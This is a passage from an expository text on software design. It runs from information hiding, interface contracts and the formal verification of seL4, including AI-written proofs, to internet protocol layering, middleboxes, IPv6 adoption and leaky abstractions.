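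The A-7E also shows why modules and levels need separate plans. *A-7E Avionics System* (Bass, 2003) reproduces part of a seven-page table listing which programs may use which others. The code that reads the inertial sensors belongs to the hardware-hiding module, but it may use a model of the aircraft's motion, which belongs to the module for software decisions. Someone could not infer this permission from the tree of modules alone.

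The project showed that information hiding was possible under severe limits, but it did not show that it saved money. Bass reports that the new software met its deadlines and had almost none of the errors that usually appear when teams combine their modules. It used memory less efficiently than the old hand-tuned code. The team stopped in 1987, after finishing the second of three planned partial versions, because it was too small to complete the whole program and thought it had learned most of what it wanted to know. One of the architects was also an author of the book that contains this account. The largest gap in the evidence is about change, which the whole design was meant to make easier. *The A-7 Project*, a University of Washington course slide, notes that the project gathered little data about actual changes.

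### Speed

Boundaries between modules can make a program slower. If Output must call a function for every letter it prints, the program may spend much of its time passing control back and forth. Parnas himself said that his design would usually be less efficient if programmers built it in the ordinary way.

He answered that a boundary in the source code need not exist in the machine code. Programmers should write as if every function were a separate routine, and a tool should copy short routines directly into the places that call them. Because the modules might no longer be visible in the machine code, the computer would also have to keep the version that people read and a record of how the two correspond. Compilers now routinely do this copying.

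This deals with the time spent on calls, but not with the unnecessary work that a program does because its modules are separate. In the 1990s a group at Xerox worked on image-processing software for a program that reads printed text. Programmers built complicated filters by combining simple ones, each of which took in one or more images and produced a new one. The code was clear, but it kept creating large images that the next filter used only once. To avoid this, programmers had to merge the inner loops of many filters. *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997) reports that the clean version had 768 lines and the efficient one 35,213. The efficient version included several other optimisations, so merging loops accounts for only part of the difference. The group thought that ordinary compilers could not be relied on to merge the loops, because this required too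 much understanding of the program.

### Concerns that cut across every boundary

Kiczales and colleagues saw the image software as an example of a wider problem, in which two properties of a program "cross-cut" each other. By their definition, this happens when the properties must be put together in different ways and yet be coordinated. In the image software, grouping the code by what the filters did gave a different division from grouping it to use memory efficiently. Alexander's newspaper rack is a similar case because it belongs to two systems at once.

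Failure handling is a more familiar example, because making a prototype robust usually takes many small additions throughout the code. Logging and security are similar. One module can hide the format of a log, but every module that has something to record still needs code to record it. A security rule may require checks wherever data enter the system. On the A-7E, technicians needed to see hardware-specific test results, so the programs that displayed them might have to change whenever the hardware did. Parnas and colleagues couldn't hide this information, so they marked the modules that supplied it as "restricted" and limited their use.

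Kiczales and colleagues proposed writing each cross-cutting concern in one place, in its own language, and having a tool called a weaver combine it with the rest of the program. In the image software, about a dozen short rules were enough to describe how to merge the loops.

There is some evidence that scattered concerns do harm. Eaddy, Zimmermann and colleagues (2008), in *Do Crosscutting Concerns Cause Defects?*, studied three programs written in Java, a language in which code is grouped into classes. They matched each requirement to the code that implemented it and then measured how widely that code was spread. If a program has n classes and class t holds a fraction c_t of a requirement's code, the degree of scattering is

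1 − n·Σ(c_t − 1/n)²/(n − 1).

With four classes, a requirement whose code is divided evenly among them scores 1, and one with 97% of its code in a single class scores about 0.08. In all three programs, requirements with higher scores tended to have more defects, with a moderate to strong correlation. This doesn't prove that scattering causes defects, because larger requirements tend to have more defects anyway and the researchers had to judge which code belonged to which requirement. But a causal link is plausible, since a programmer who changes a scattered requirement has to find every piece of it.

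### Forecasting change

The hardest part of Parnas's rule is the word "likely". Parnas and colleagues describe the rule as an attempt to minimise the expected cost of software. If change i has probability p_i and would cost c_i to make, the expected cost of changes is

Σ p_i·c_i.

Designers control how much work each change takes by choosing the boundaries, but they have to guess how likely each change is. For example, the A-7E team assumed that the Navy would replace devices one at a time, or the computer alone, but not all the hardware at once. The team asked experts on aircraft software to review such guesses. Parnas later admitted that he had used modules to hide facts that turned out to be fixed for fundamental reasons. He also warned that a designer might wrongly treat something as permanent, such as the length of a local telephone number.

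Parnas even missed a decision in the index program. Every module's code treats a line as a list of words and a word as a list of characters, which makes sorting slow, because the program has to compare words letter by letter repeatedly. Sorting the individual words once and numbering them would be much faster. With bridge as 1, cold as 2, old as 3, river as 4 and stone as 5, "old stone bridge" becomes 3, 5, 1, and the program can sort the shifts by comparing numbers. But no single module can make this improvement, because the interfaces between modules all represent words as characters. Parnas wrote in 2002 that only one person had noticed the flaw, although teachers had used the example for 30 years.

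Forecasting also takes time, and the people who do it may not benefit. *Changeability I*, a set of university lecture notes on information hiding, says that most of the cost of software comes after initial development. But Parnas pointed out that a manager who won't be responsible for maintenance has little reason to spend money making it cheaper. Even a good division may not last if nobody records the reasons for it. Parnas had seen maintenance programmers undo sound decisions that made no sense to them. When he explained the advantages of one such structure to a man at a company, the man replied that it was too bad they had changed it.

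## What must an interface promise so that nobody has to look inside?

The interface descriptions that Parnas's students relied on had to contain more than a list of calls. Suppose a bank's software has an account module with a call withdraw(amount). Other programmers can't tell from the name what happens if the amount exceeds the balance. If the description doesn't specify this, they have to read the module's code, which the interface was meant to make unnecessary.

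### Obligations on both sides

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R for promises about programs. It means that if statement P is true before program Q starts, statement R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the withdrawal, a suitable choice is

(0 < amount ≤ balance) {withdraw(amount)} (balance = old balance − amount).

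An account holding 100 must therefore hold 70 after a withdrawal of 30. The notation leaves open what happens if someone asks for 130.

A module can also have an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every call. Here it might be balance ≥ 0. Hoare's rule for assignments gives a mechanical way to check that a withdrawal, implemented as balance := balance − amount, preserves it. To find what must be true before this instruction for a statement to be true after it, replace "balance" in the statement with "balance − amount". This turns balance ≥ 0 into balance − amount ≥ 0, or amount ≤ balance, which the precondition already requires. Unlike a test, which covers a single case, this check covers every amount and balance. The other half of the precondition, 0 < amount, rules out withdrawing a negative amount such as −50, which would increase the balance.

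Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, compares such statements to a business contract. His example is a Paris courier who must deliver a parcel within four hours, provided that it weighs no more than 5 kilograms and the customer pays 100 francs. What is an obligation for one side is usually a benefit for the other:

| Party | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Calling program | Ask for a positive amount no larger than the balance | The balance falls by exactly that amount |
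| Account module | Reduce the balance by exactly that amount | No need to handle negative amounts or overdrafts |

The contract also settles whose fault an error is. If the precondition is false when the call arrives, the bug is in the calling program. If the precondition is true but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the account module. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, can check both conditions while a program runs.

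Meyer opposed the common advice that every module should check everything, because redundant checks add code and more places for errors. He wanted either the caller or the called module to make each check, but not both. This makes sense among colleagues on one project, but a bank can't rely on a stranger's program to check the balance first. The bank's module should take any request and be guaranteed to reject the bad ones, which means a weaker precondition and more checking inside the module.

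Preconditions also become less dependable when several programs run at once. Meyer's example is a queue that has room when a program checks it but is full by the time the program adds an item. Similarly, a cash machine might find 100 in a joint account, but the other holder withdraws 50 just before the machine requests 80.

### When one component can replace another

Hoare observed that a programmer can always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same specification. But a replacement often has a slightly different specification. In 1994, Liskov and Wing proposed in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* that in such cases, whatever users can prove about the original from its specification must also be true of the replacement.

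For each call, the replacement may therefore require less but not more, and guarantee more but not less. With ⇒ for "implies",

old precondition ⇒ new precondition, and new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition.

An account that refuses withdrawals above 500 violates the first condition because some calls that used to work will fail. If the account instead keeps every original promise and also promises to record the time of each withdrawal, it satisfies both conditions.

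An account with an overdraft of 200 also satisfies both conditions, since it accepts every withdrawal the old one accepted and subtracts the right amount. But it isn't a safe replacement if several programs share it. A program written for the old account would never overdraw the new one, but another program could, and the first might then find a negative balance that its programmer had ruled out. Liskov and Wing had shared data in mind, so they require the replacement to preserve the original's invariants and any constraints on how it changes over time, such as a rule that a set may grow but never shrink.

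Matching call names is a much weaker test. A stack and a queue may both have calls named put and get, but a stack returns the newest item and a queue the oldest, so a program written for one will probably fail with the other. A stack can replace a "bag", however, because a bag's contract allows get to return any item. The rule protects only users who rely on nothing beyond the specification, so a program that depends on the order in which a particular bag happens to return its items may still break.

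### Joining components without opening them

Contracts also let an engineer connect components without studying their code. Suppose a cash machine's keypad module guarantees that the amount is a multiple of 10 between 10 and 300, and its dispenser, which holds only ten-pound notes, requires a multiple of 10. The guarantee implies the requirement, so the two fit. Hoare's rule of composition generalizes this. If P {A} R and R {B} S, then running A and then B takes the system from P to S. A chain of a hundred components needs one check at each connection, plus a check that each component meets its contract.

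Checking modules separately can take far less computation than checking the whole system. A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can get into. A state is one combination of all the values the system stores. Ten modules with 100 states each have up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, which would take more than three million years to examine at a million per second. Taken one at a time, the modules have only 1,000 states in total. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this growth in the number of states as the usual obstacle to checking such systems directly, and reasoning about the parts separately as a way to reduce it.

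The interfaces add to the 1,000, because checking a module alone requires a stand-in for its surroundings. If each stand-in has ten states, each module has up to 1,000 combinations to check, or 10,000 for all ten. The stand-in must be simple, because one that reproduced all the states of the other nine modules would have 10¹⁸ states, and checking a single module with it would involve up to 10²⁰ combinations, as many as checking the whole system at once.

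Lamport (1998), in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, is sceptical of the whole approach. He argues that when people write the proof, dividing the system merely rearranges the steps they would have needed anyway, and adds the work of describing each part's surroundings. He allows two exceptions. The division may make the parts small enough for a model checker, or a component may be intended for several systems. His argument is persuasive if the goal is to prove one finished system correct once, but engineers often want to reuse modules, so the second exception covers much of their work.

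### Circular promises

The keypad affects the dispenser but not the other way round. But many components respond to each other continually, so each is part of the other's surroundings. In such cases, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning. They first prove that each component meets its guarantee as long as its surroundings meet some assumption, then show that the guarantees together imply all the assumptions. This is circular, since the proof of each guarantee relies on the others.

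*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows when circular assumptions between components are harmless. In its example, two components are connected to each other. Component 1 guarantees never to send a "1" as long as it has not received a "2". Component 2 guarantees never to send a "2" as long as it has not received a "1". Neither signal will ever appear, because the component that sent the first one would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held.

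The same reasoning fails when "eventually" replaces "never" in the guarantees. Component 1 now guarantees that it will eventually send a "1" if it eventually receives a "2", and component 2 makes the matching guarantee. The reasoning would imply that both signals will appear, but neither will if each component waits for the other. It fails because it relies on finding a first violation, and waiting forever violates neither guarantee.

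A promise that something bad will never happen is a safety property, and a promise that something good will eventually happen is a liveness property. Abadi and Lamport proved that the circular argument works, under some technical conditions, if the assumptions are all safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness, which matters because a system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing, as when a cash machine avoids overdrawing accounts by never paying out.

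Their first formulation allowed a component to break its guarantee and still count as correct if its surroundings later broke the assumption made about them. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport fixed this by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

### What ordinary contracts leave out

An account module could meet the contract for withdraw and still take an hour, fill the computer's memory, drain a phone's battery or copy the customer's PIN to a public file. A contract written in Hoare's notation doesn't even guarantee that a program will finish, only what will be true if it does.

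Engineers can write contracts for these matters too. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a mathematical model in which a component's contracts cover both what it computes and other aspects of its behaviour. Contracts for these other aspects can be harder to combine, though, because modules that never call each other may still share a processor, memory or battery. Two modules that each finish within 10 milliseconds when tested alone may both take longer than that when they run together.

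A component's purpose is harder still to put in a contract. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was supposed to "leave all controlled variables as they were" if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought they meant settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add more catalyst. The program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. One could still have proved that the code met the requirement as the programmers understood it.

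Shaw suggests replacing complete, all-or-nothing specifications with "credentials". Each entry in a credential names a property, its value, how much confidence it deserves and where it came from. An entry might record a response time of 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high confidence, from a benchmark. Credentials describe most software more accurately, and Shaw argues that assurances about AI's results can only be probabilistic. But engineers lose the simple test for whether two components can be connected, because a guarantee that probably holds doesn't imply the next component's precondition.

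### The cost of a proved kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work a strong contract takes. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so an error in it can undermine every program that runs on it. In 2009 a team at the University of New South Wales completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's code does only what its specification allows.

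The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each call does, a more detailed design, and the code itself, written in C. The team proved that the design allows everything the code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design can do. Someone who writes software for seL4 can therefore reason from the specification, which is about a third as long as the code. The contract also requires very little of users, because the proof covers every possible program running on the kernel, including malicious ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash or loop forever.

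According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which the proof took about 20 and designing and writing the kernel took little more than two. Nearly half of the work on the proof went into methods and tools, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, after student projects and work on another version of the kernel had found only 16.

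Much of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated. Deleting an object, for example, is safe only because of several facts about data elsewhere in memory. The kernel has a clear boundary, but its inside is tightly coupled, so the team had to treat it largely as a whole. This approach is feasible only for small systems. Lamport reckons that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. By his estimate, a 1,900-line description of a computer's memory protocol would need a proof about 1,500 times as long as that for a 50-line algorithm.

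The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the team has since extended the proof to the compiled machine code, security properties and more types of hardware. Each new kernel feature needs new proof work.

### Proofs written by AI

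Writing proofs is a good job for AI, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each one mechanically. Nobody has to trust the language model, or even read its proof, as long as they understand the theorem.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step achieves. The model was tested on theorems whose proofs were kept out of its training data. Given each theorem with relevant definitions and already proved results, it proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems and 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects. The best earlier result on seL4, using OpenAI's GPT-4, was 27.06%, but it came from a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The new model has only 7 billion weights, far fewer than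 leading models, so AI could probably score much higher.

Knowledge of a project's own methods seems to matter a great deal. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a sample theorem as coming from seL4 but misused a proof command designed for this kind of work, and still failed after several rounds of feedback from the checker. Zhang and colleagues' model had seen many examples of how seL4's proofs work. The two models' failure is evidence from only one theorem.

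These results show that AI can take over a substantial part of proof writing, but they don't show how many of seL4's 20 person-years it would have saved. The half of the theorems that the model couldn't prove may well include the hardest. People had also already worked out what to prove, including the invariants, and Lamport counts discovering an invariant among the hard parts of a proof. Someone must still write the specification, which took about four person-months for seL4. That was a small part of the original work, but it would be a much larger part if proofs took little work. A proof checker can't detect a mistake like the one at the chemical reactor, where people understood the requirement differently.

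## How does layering let the internet grow without central design?

One group wrote all of seL4 and could prove that it met a demanding contract. The internet joins equipment and software from thousands of organisations, most of which have never consulted one another. They share a very weak contract, the Internet Protocol (IP), under which the network tries to carry a small packet of data to a numbered address, but the packet may never arrive.

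### One web request

Suppose someone at home opens a railway timetable on a laptop. The browser writes a request in HTTP (Hypertext Transfer Protocol), the set of rules for messages between browsers and web servers. The request names the site and page but contains nothing about cables, radio or routes.

The browser hands the request to software for TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which makes an unreliable network look like a reliable stream of bytes. TCP numbers the bytes, splits long messages into segments and adds a port number that identifies the right program on the server. It also adds a checksum, a number calculated from the data that lets the server detect most changes made on the way. The laptop keeps a copy of each segment and resends it if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Most sites require the browser to encrypt the request before TCP handles it. QUIC, a newer alternative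 to TCP, combines encryption with reliable delivery.

IP software puts each segment in a packet with the addresses of the laptop and the server. It adds a counter that every router lowers by one, so that stray packets don't circulate forever. TCP and IP each add at least 20 bytes, so a 300-byte request becomes a packet of at least 340. The Wi-Fi hardware then wraps the packet in a frame with its own checksum and the hardware addresses of the laptop and the home router.

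The home router removes the frame, reads the packet's destination address, chooses the next link and wraps the packet in a new frame for that link, perhaps an optical fibre. A dozen more routers may do the same. The server removes the layers in reverse order until its web software can read the original request, then sends the timetable back in the same way.

| Layer | What it adds | What it reads | What it ignores |
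|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | The site and page wanted | The request or the reply | How the message travels |
| TCP or QUIC | Port numbers, sequence numbers, a check for errors | The same items, to restore order and find gaps | What the message means, and its route |
| IP | Source and destination addresses, a hop counter | The destination address, at every router | The packet's contents and the type of link |
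| Wi-Fi | Hardware addresses for one hop, a checksum | The same items, at the other end of the hop | Where the packet is ultimately going |

### The narrow waist

If each of 50 applications had to work directly with each of 20 link technologies, programmers would need 50 × 20 = 1,000 adapters. With IP in between, each application and each link needs only one, for a total of 70. The inventor of a twenty-first link would have to write 50 adapters without IP, but with IP would write only one and wouldn't need to know what the applications were. Engineers call such a shared layer a narrow waist because a drawing of the whole stack looks like an hourglass.

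The people who designed IP wanted this variety. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, describes their main goal as connecting networks that already existed, such as the US defence research network ARPANET and a packet radio network. He then lists seven further goals in order of importance:

1. Communication should continue when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet should support several types of service.
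3. It should accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations should be able to manage their own parts.
5. It should be cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer should take little effort.
7. It should be possible to account for the resources people use.

Clark stressed that a different order of goals would have produced a different architecture. Survival came first because the network was for military use, and a commercial operator would probably have moved accounting up from last place. To meet the first goal, the designers kept the record of each conversation in the computers at its two ends, so those computers can replace anything lost when a router crashes. To meet the third, they assumed only that a network could carry a packet of reasonable size with reasonable reliability.

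The second goal led them to split a single protocol into TCP and IP. A phone call can tolerate a missing packet better than a pause while TCP resends it. Such applications can use UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, which adds little to IP beyond port numbers and a checksum.

The internet did require some central design. A small group specified IP, and someone has to hand out addresses so that no two computers on the public internet use the same one. But nobody has to approve a new application or a new kind of link.

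### The end-to-end argument

Reliable delivery would be useful to many applications, so it may seem odd to leave it out of the shared layer. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why with the example of a program that copies a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. They listed five things that could go wrong:

- A's disk may return incorrect data.
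- Software on either computer may make a mistake in copying the data.
- A processor or memory may suffer a brief fault.
- The network may lose, change or duplicate a packet.
- Either computer may crash partway through.

A perfect network would remove only the fourth. To deal with the others, the program can store a checksum with the file. After the transfer, B reads the new copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, the program tries again. This check also catches network errors, so extra reliability inside the network makes retries rarer but doesn't make the final result more correct.

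Some programmers at MIT assumed that their network was reliable because it checked every packet on each hop between gateways. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data within its memory, where the checks didn't apply. Source files of an operating system passed through this gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to find and correct the damage by comparing the files with old listings.

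The general argument is that the network cannot completely provide some functions by itself, because they depend on information that only the application has. ARPANET acknowledged every message it delivered, but these acknowledgments were of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could send.

The right answer also depends on the application. In a live conversation, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so the network should not delay the call to repair a damaged packet. With a recorded message, a short delay is harmless and the listener can't ask for a repeat, so accuracy matters more. A network that handled damaged packets the same way for every application would serve one of these two badly.

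### When repairs along the way pay

Saltzer and colleagues didn't conclude that the lower layers should ignore errors. Suppose that a packet has to cross h hops and that each hop loses it with probability p. It gets through with probability (1 − p)^h, so a sender who relies only on retries from the beginning needs an average of

1/(1 − p)^h

attempts. Each attempt uses (1 − (1 − p)^h)/p links on average before the packet arrives or disappears. If each hop repairs its own losses instead, the packet needs 1/(1 − p) transmissions per hop. For ten hops, leaving aside lost acknowledgements, the results are:

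| Loss per hop | Attempts from the beginning | Link transmissions, retrying from the beginning | Link transmissions, repairing each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 41.6 | 12.5 |

At 1% loss, repairs on each hop save about 5% of the transmissions, which may not justify the extra mechanism. At 20% loss, they save 70% of the transmissions and avoid eight long waits for acknowledgements that never arrive. Radio is prone to interference, so Wi-Fi hardware resends lost frames. The file-transfer program still needs its final check in both cases.

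Long files make the problem worse. If a network drops one packet in a hundred and the program resends the whole file after any loss, a file of 1,000 packets needs about 23,000 attempts on average. Tempus the watchmaker failed for the same reason, because each interruption made him start again. TCP avoids this by resending only the missing packets, so it sends about 1,010 in total. The computers at each end do this without help from the routers. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treated where to make such repairs as a trade-off. A repair inside the network may be quicker, but it adds overhead for applications that don't need it, and the network has less information about what each application needs.

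### Why a weak contract admits more networks

Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, restated part of this reasoning as a theorem. He treats a layer's specification as a set of logical statements, much like Hoare's preconditions and postconditions. Specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if everything in S₁ follows from S₂. Let pre(S) be all the lower-level services on which engineers could build S, and post(S) all the applications that they could build on S. If S₁ is weaker than S₂, then

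pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂) and post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂).

The proof is short. Any service that can support the stronger specification can also support the weaker one, since it does everything the weaker one requires. Any application that can run on the weaker specification can also run on the stronger one.

For example, suppose S₂ guarantees that every packet arrives within a twentieth of a second, while S₁ allows packets to arrive late or not at all. A lightly used fibre could support either, but a satellite far from Earth could support only S₁. Email would work on both, but a remote-controlled crane might need S₂.

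According to the second half of the theorem, weakening the shared layer can never increase the number of possible applications. This contradicts a common view of the hourglass, in which a thinner waist is better for everyone. Beck's answer is "minimal sufficiency", which means deciding which applications are necessary and then looking for the weakest layer that can support them all. The most important choice is therefore which applications to count as necessary, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

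The theorem also covers only what engineers could build, not what they will find worth building. In BLOG@CACM's *Minimal Sufficiency*, Beck adds that formal specifications often leave out performance and security, and that many pairs of specifications can't be ranked because neither is weaker than the other. He calls the end-to-end principle "at best informal and arguably logically invalid." The principle is certainly informal, since nobody can say whether the network performs a function "completely" without a specification of that function. But the file-transfer example doesn't depend on a general principle, only on the fact that files can be damaged in places the network doesn't check.

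### Why the waist stays the same

Until the early 1990s, IP competed with several other protocols, including Novell's IPX. Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, built a simulation called EvoArch to explore why one protocol might win and then last for decades.

EvoArch starts with ten layers of ten protocols. New protocols keep appearing, and each picks the protocols it will use from the layer below at random. The chance of picking any given one is 90% in the bottom layer and falls steadily towards the top, because lower layers offer more general services. Every protocol in the top layer has a value of 1, and the value of any other is the sum of the values of the protocols that use it. One protocol competes with another in the same layer if it serves at least 60% of the other's users. If r is a protocol's value divided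 by that of its strongest competitor, and r is less than 1, the protocol dies in that round with probability

e^(−r/(1 − r)).

A protocol worth half as much as its strongest competitor therefore has a 37% chance of dying, while one worth nine tenths as much has a chance of about 0.01%.

In 1,000 runs, the stack nearly always developed a narrow waist in the middle. Near the top, protocols share few users and so rarely compete. Near the bottom, almost everything uses almost everything, so competitors have similar values and survive. In the middle, each protocol has about a 50% chance of attracting any given user, and luck makes the biggest difference at those odds. A few protocols get far ahead and eliminate the rest. The longest-lived protocol at the waist usually lasted for more than half of the 100-round run, whereas 90% of the others there disappeared within 20 rounds.

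The protocols that survived were often mediocre. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis gave each protocol a random quality score that affected its value, the longest-lived one at the waist came from the lower half of the range in about 30% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if quality had made no difference. They also suggest that TCP and UDP protect IP. A new rival to IP would need new transport protocols that use it, and these rarely survive against TCP and UDP.

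Reviewers objected that EvoArch had to produce an hourglass because its designers already knew the answer. One offered a simpler explanation, that IP does little except provide worldwide addresses, and nobody needs two systems for that. *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) describes the work as easily the most discussed in the conference's hallways, where some researchers found it fascinating and others insisted that it did not resemble reality. EvoArch shows that an hourglass can form without a plan. But according to Clark's account, IP's designers did have one, so the model is more useful for explaining why IP has been so hard to replace.

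### Devices that look inside packets

Routers on today's internet often read far more than the destination address. A middlebox is a device inside the network that does more than forward packets. A firewall blocks unwanted traffic, often based on port numbers and the state of a TCP connection. An address translator lets a household share one public address by rewriting the addresses and port numbers in every packet. If the translator handles only TCP and UDP, a new transport protocol may fail even though the computers at both ends support it.

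Such devices break the layering, but many serve a good purpose. In their 2001 paper *Rethinking the Design of the Internet*, Marjory Blumenthal and Clark argue that the early internet connected people who mostly wanted to cooperate, and that this is no longer true. In the file-transfer example, both ends want the copy to succeed. But when one end is sending spam or trying to break in, the other can't rely on it to perform any check. Users may not be able to trust the software on their own computers either. A firewall gives an organisation one place to protect hundreds of machines that it can't secure one by one, and two strangers doing business may want a third party between them.

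Saltzer and colleagues had already allowed for something similar. They wanted applications to encrypt their own data, but accepted that a network might also encrypt everything to stop a misbehaving program from leaking secrets. In a later paper, Clark and Blumenthal proposed putting functions wherever people can trust someone to carry them out. This is a strong defence of a firewall that a company installs for itself, but a much weaker defence of a device that an internet provider installs without its customers' knowledge.

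In *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011) measured the damage to new protocols by asking volunteers to run a program that sent unusual TCP packets to a server, which reported exactly what it had received. They tested 142 networks in 24 countries and found that at least 25% of the paths interfered with TCP beyond basic firewalling. Many of the volunteers were internet engineers and 41 of the networks were in Japan, so the sample may not represent ordinary users.

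TCP's designers had left room for new features by including options, which a computer is supposed to ignore if it doesn't recognise them. On the port for unencrypted web traffic, 14% of paths removed an unknown option, compared with 4% on a port that no standard application used, but none discarded the packet because of it. Other changes were riskier. In one test, the program acknowledged data that would not have passed through a middlebox, and about a quarter of the paths handled this incorrectly.

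These findings shaped Multipath TCP, which lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile network for the same connection. If the bytes were numbered once and divided between the two paths, a middlebox on either path would see gaps, so the designers gave each path its own unbroken numbering and added a second set of numbers for putting the data back together. TCP options record how the two sets correspond. Some firewalls change a path's starting number to make it harder for attackers to guess, so these records identify a path's bytes by their distance from its starting number. The designers also added a checksum to detect any changes a device made to the contents, and a way to fall back to ordinary TCP.

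Even careful testing may miss some problems. Honda and colleagues found that every path that let an unknown option through when a connection opened also let such options through later. But in *Lessons learned*, Paasch describes Apple's experience with two other TCP extensions, where some middleboxes accepted the opening exchange and then disrupted the connection, sometimes long afterwards.

### QUIC's solution

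The makers of these middleboxes had come to rely on details of TCP that its designers meant to leave open to change, an example of Hyrum's law. QUIC's designers responded by encrypting most of the information that TCP leaves visible, such as sequence numbers and acknowledgements, and they recommend varying some of the fields that remain visible. QUIC also travels inside UDP packets, which most middleboxes already let through. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) judges that QUIC's approach would solve a significant part of the problem, and contrasts it with the effort Multipath TCP's designers put into anticipating every kind of interference.

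Encryption enforces information hiding in a way that a written standard can't, because a middlebox can't depend on a sequence number it is unable to read. But encryption shuts out helpful devices along with harmful ones. Since the 1990s, many network operators have used proxies that step into TCP connections and repair losses on a bad link without cooperation from the computers at the ends. The calculation for 20% loss shows how much such repairs can save. These proxies can't do the same for QUIC, so operators have to improve the link itself or get the computers at the ends to cooperate.

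### Replacing the waist

Adding an application or a link to the hourglass takes one new adapter, but replacing the middle layer means changing all 70 adapters. The internet has been going through such a replacement for decades. IPv4, the common version of IP, has 32-bit addresses, which allow for about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than one per person. Its replacement, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses, enough for any foreseeable number of devices. But an IPv6-only computer can't communicate with an IPv4-only one unless something translates between them. Early adopters therefore had to run both versions and gained little, while address translators made the shortage of IPv4 addresses bearable for everyone else.

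Akhshabi and Dovrolis argued in 2011 that IPv6 was in a weak position because it competed with IPv4 for the same users and offered them little except more addresses. They recommended presenting it as a second protocol for new services. Adoption has since gone much further than their model, EvoArch, would suggest. Michaelson's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that about half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6. In Brazil, 60% of internet users had IPv6 by 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. EvoArch held the quality of each protocol constant, but IPv4 became less attractive as its addresses ran out.

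Counting users makes the move to IPv6 look more complete than it is. At the end of 2025, 77% of China's internet users were active on IPv6, but it carried only 34% of the country's traffic, according to 宫 (2026) in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. IPv6's share of traffic was 71% on mobile networks and 32% on fixed ones. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* finds that more than half of the website hosts it measured offer IPv6, largely because a few big companies have turned it on for their customers.

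Some operators have begun to run networks without IPv4. Large AI computing clusters can use up even the private IPv4 addresses that organisations reuse internally, sometimes before running short of processors or power. In November 2026, Google began letting customers run some of these clusters on IPv6 alone (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*). The clusters still need a translator to reach IPv4-only parts of the internet.

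## Why do users come to depend on details an interface was meant to hide?

The makers of middleboxes depended on details of TCP that its designers had meant to leave open. Users of ordinary software similarly come to depend on hidden details, for two different reasons. Sometimes a detail affects them whether they want it to or not, as when a program runs slowly because of how the memory beneath it works. Sometimes they rely, often without noticing, on behaviour that nobody promised, and a later change breaks their programs.

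### Leaky abstractions

The programmer Joel Spolsky named the first problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software. His law is that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." For example, TCP makes an unreliable network look reliable, but it can't deliver anything if the network cable is cut.

Another of his examples is a program that goes through a large table. Suppose it adds up all the whole numbers in a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. It can go row by row or column by column and get the same total, but the running time may be very different. Many programming languages store a table in memory one row after another. When the processor needs a number, it copies a whole chunk of memory, typically 64 bytes, into a small, fast memory called the cache. If each number takes up 8 bytes, a chunk contains eight numbers that are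 next to each other in a row.

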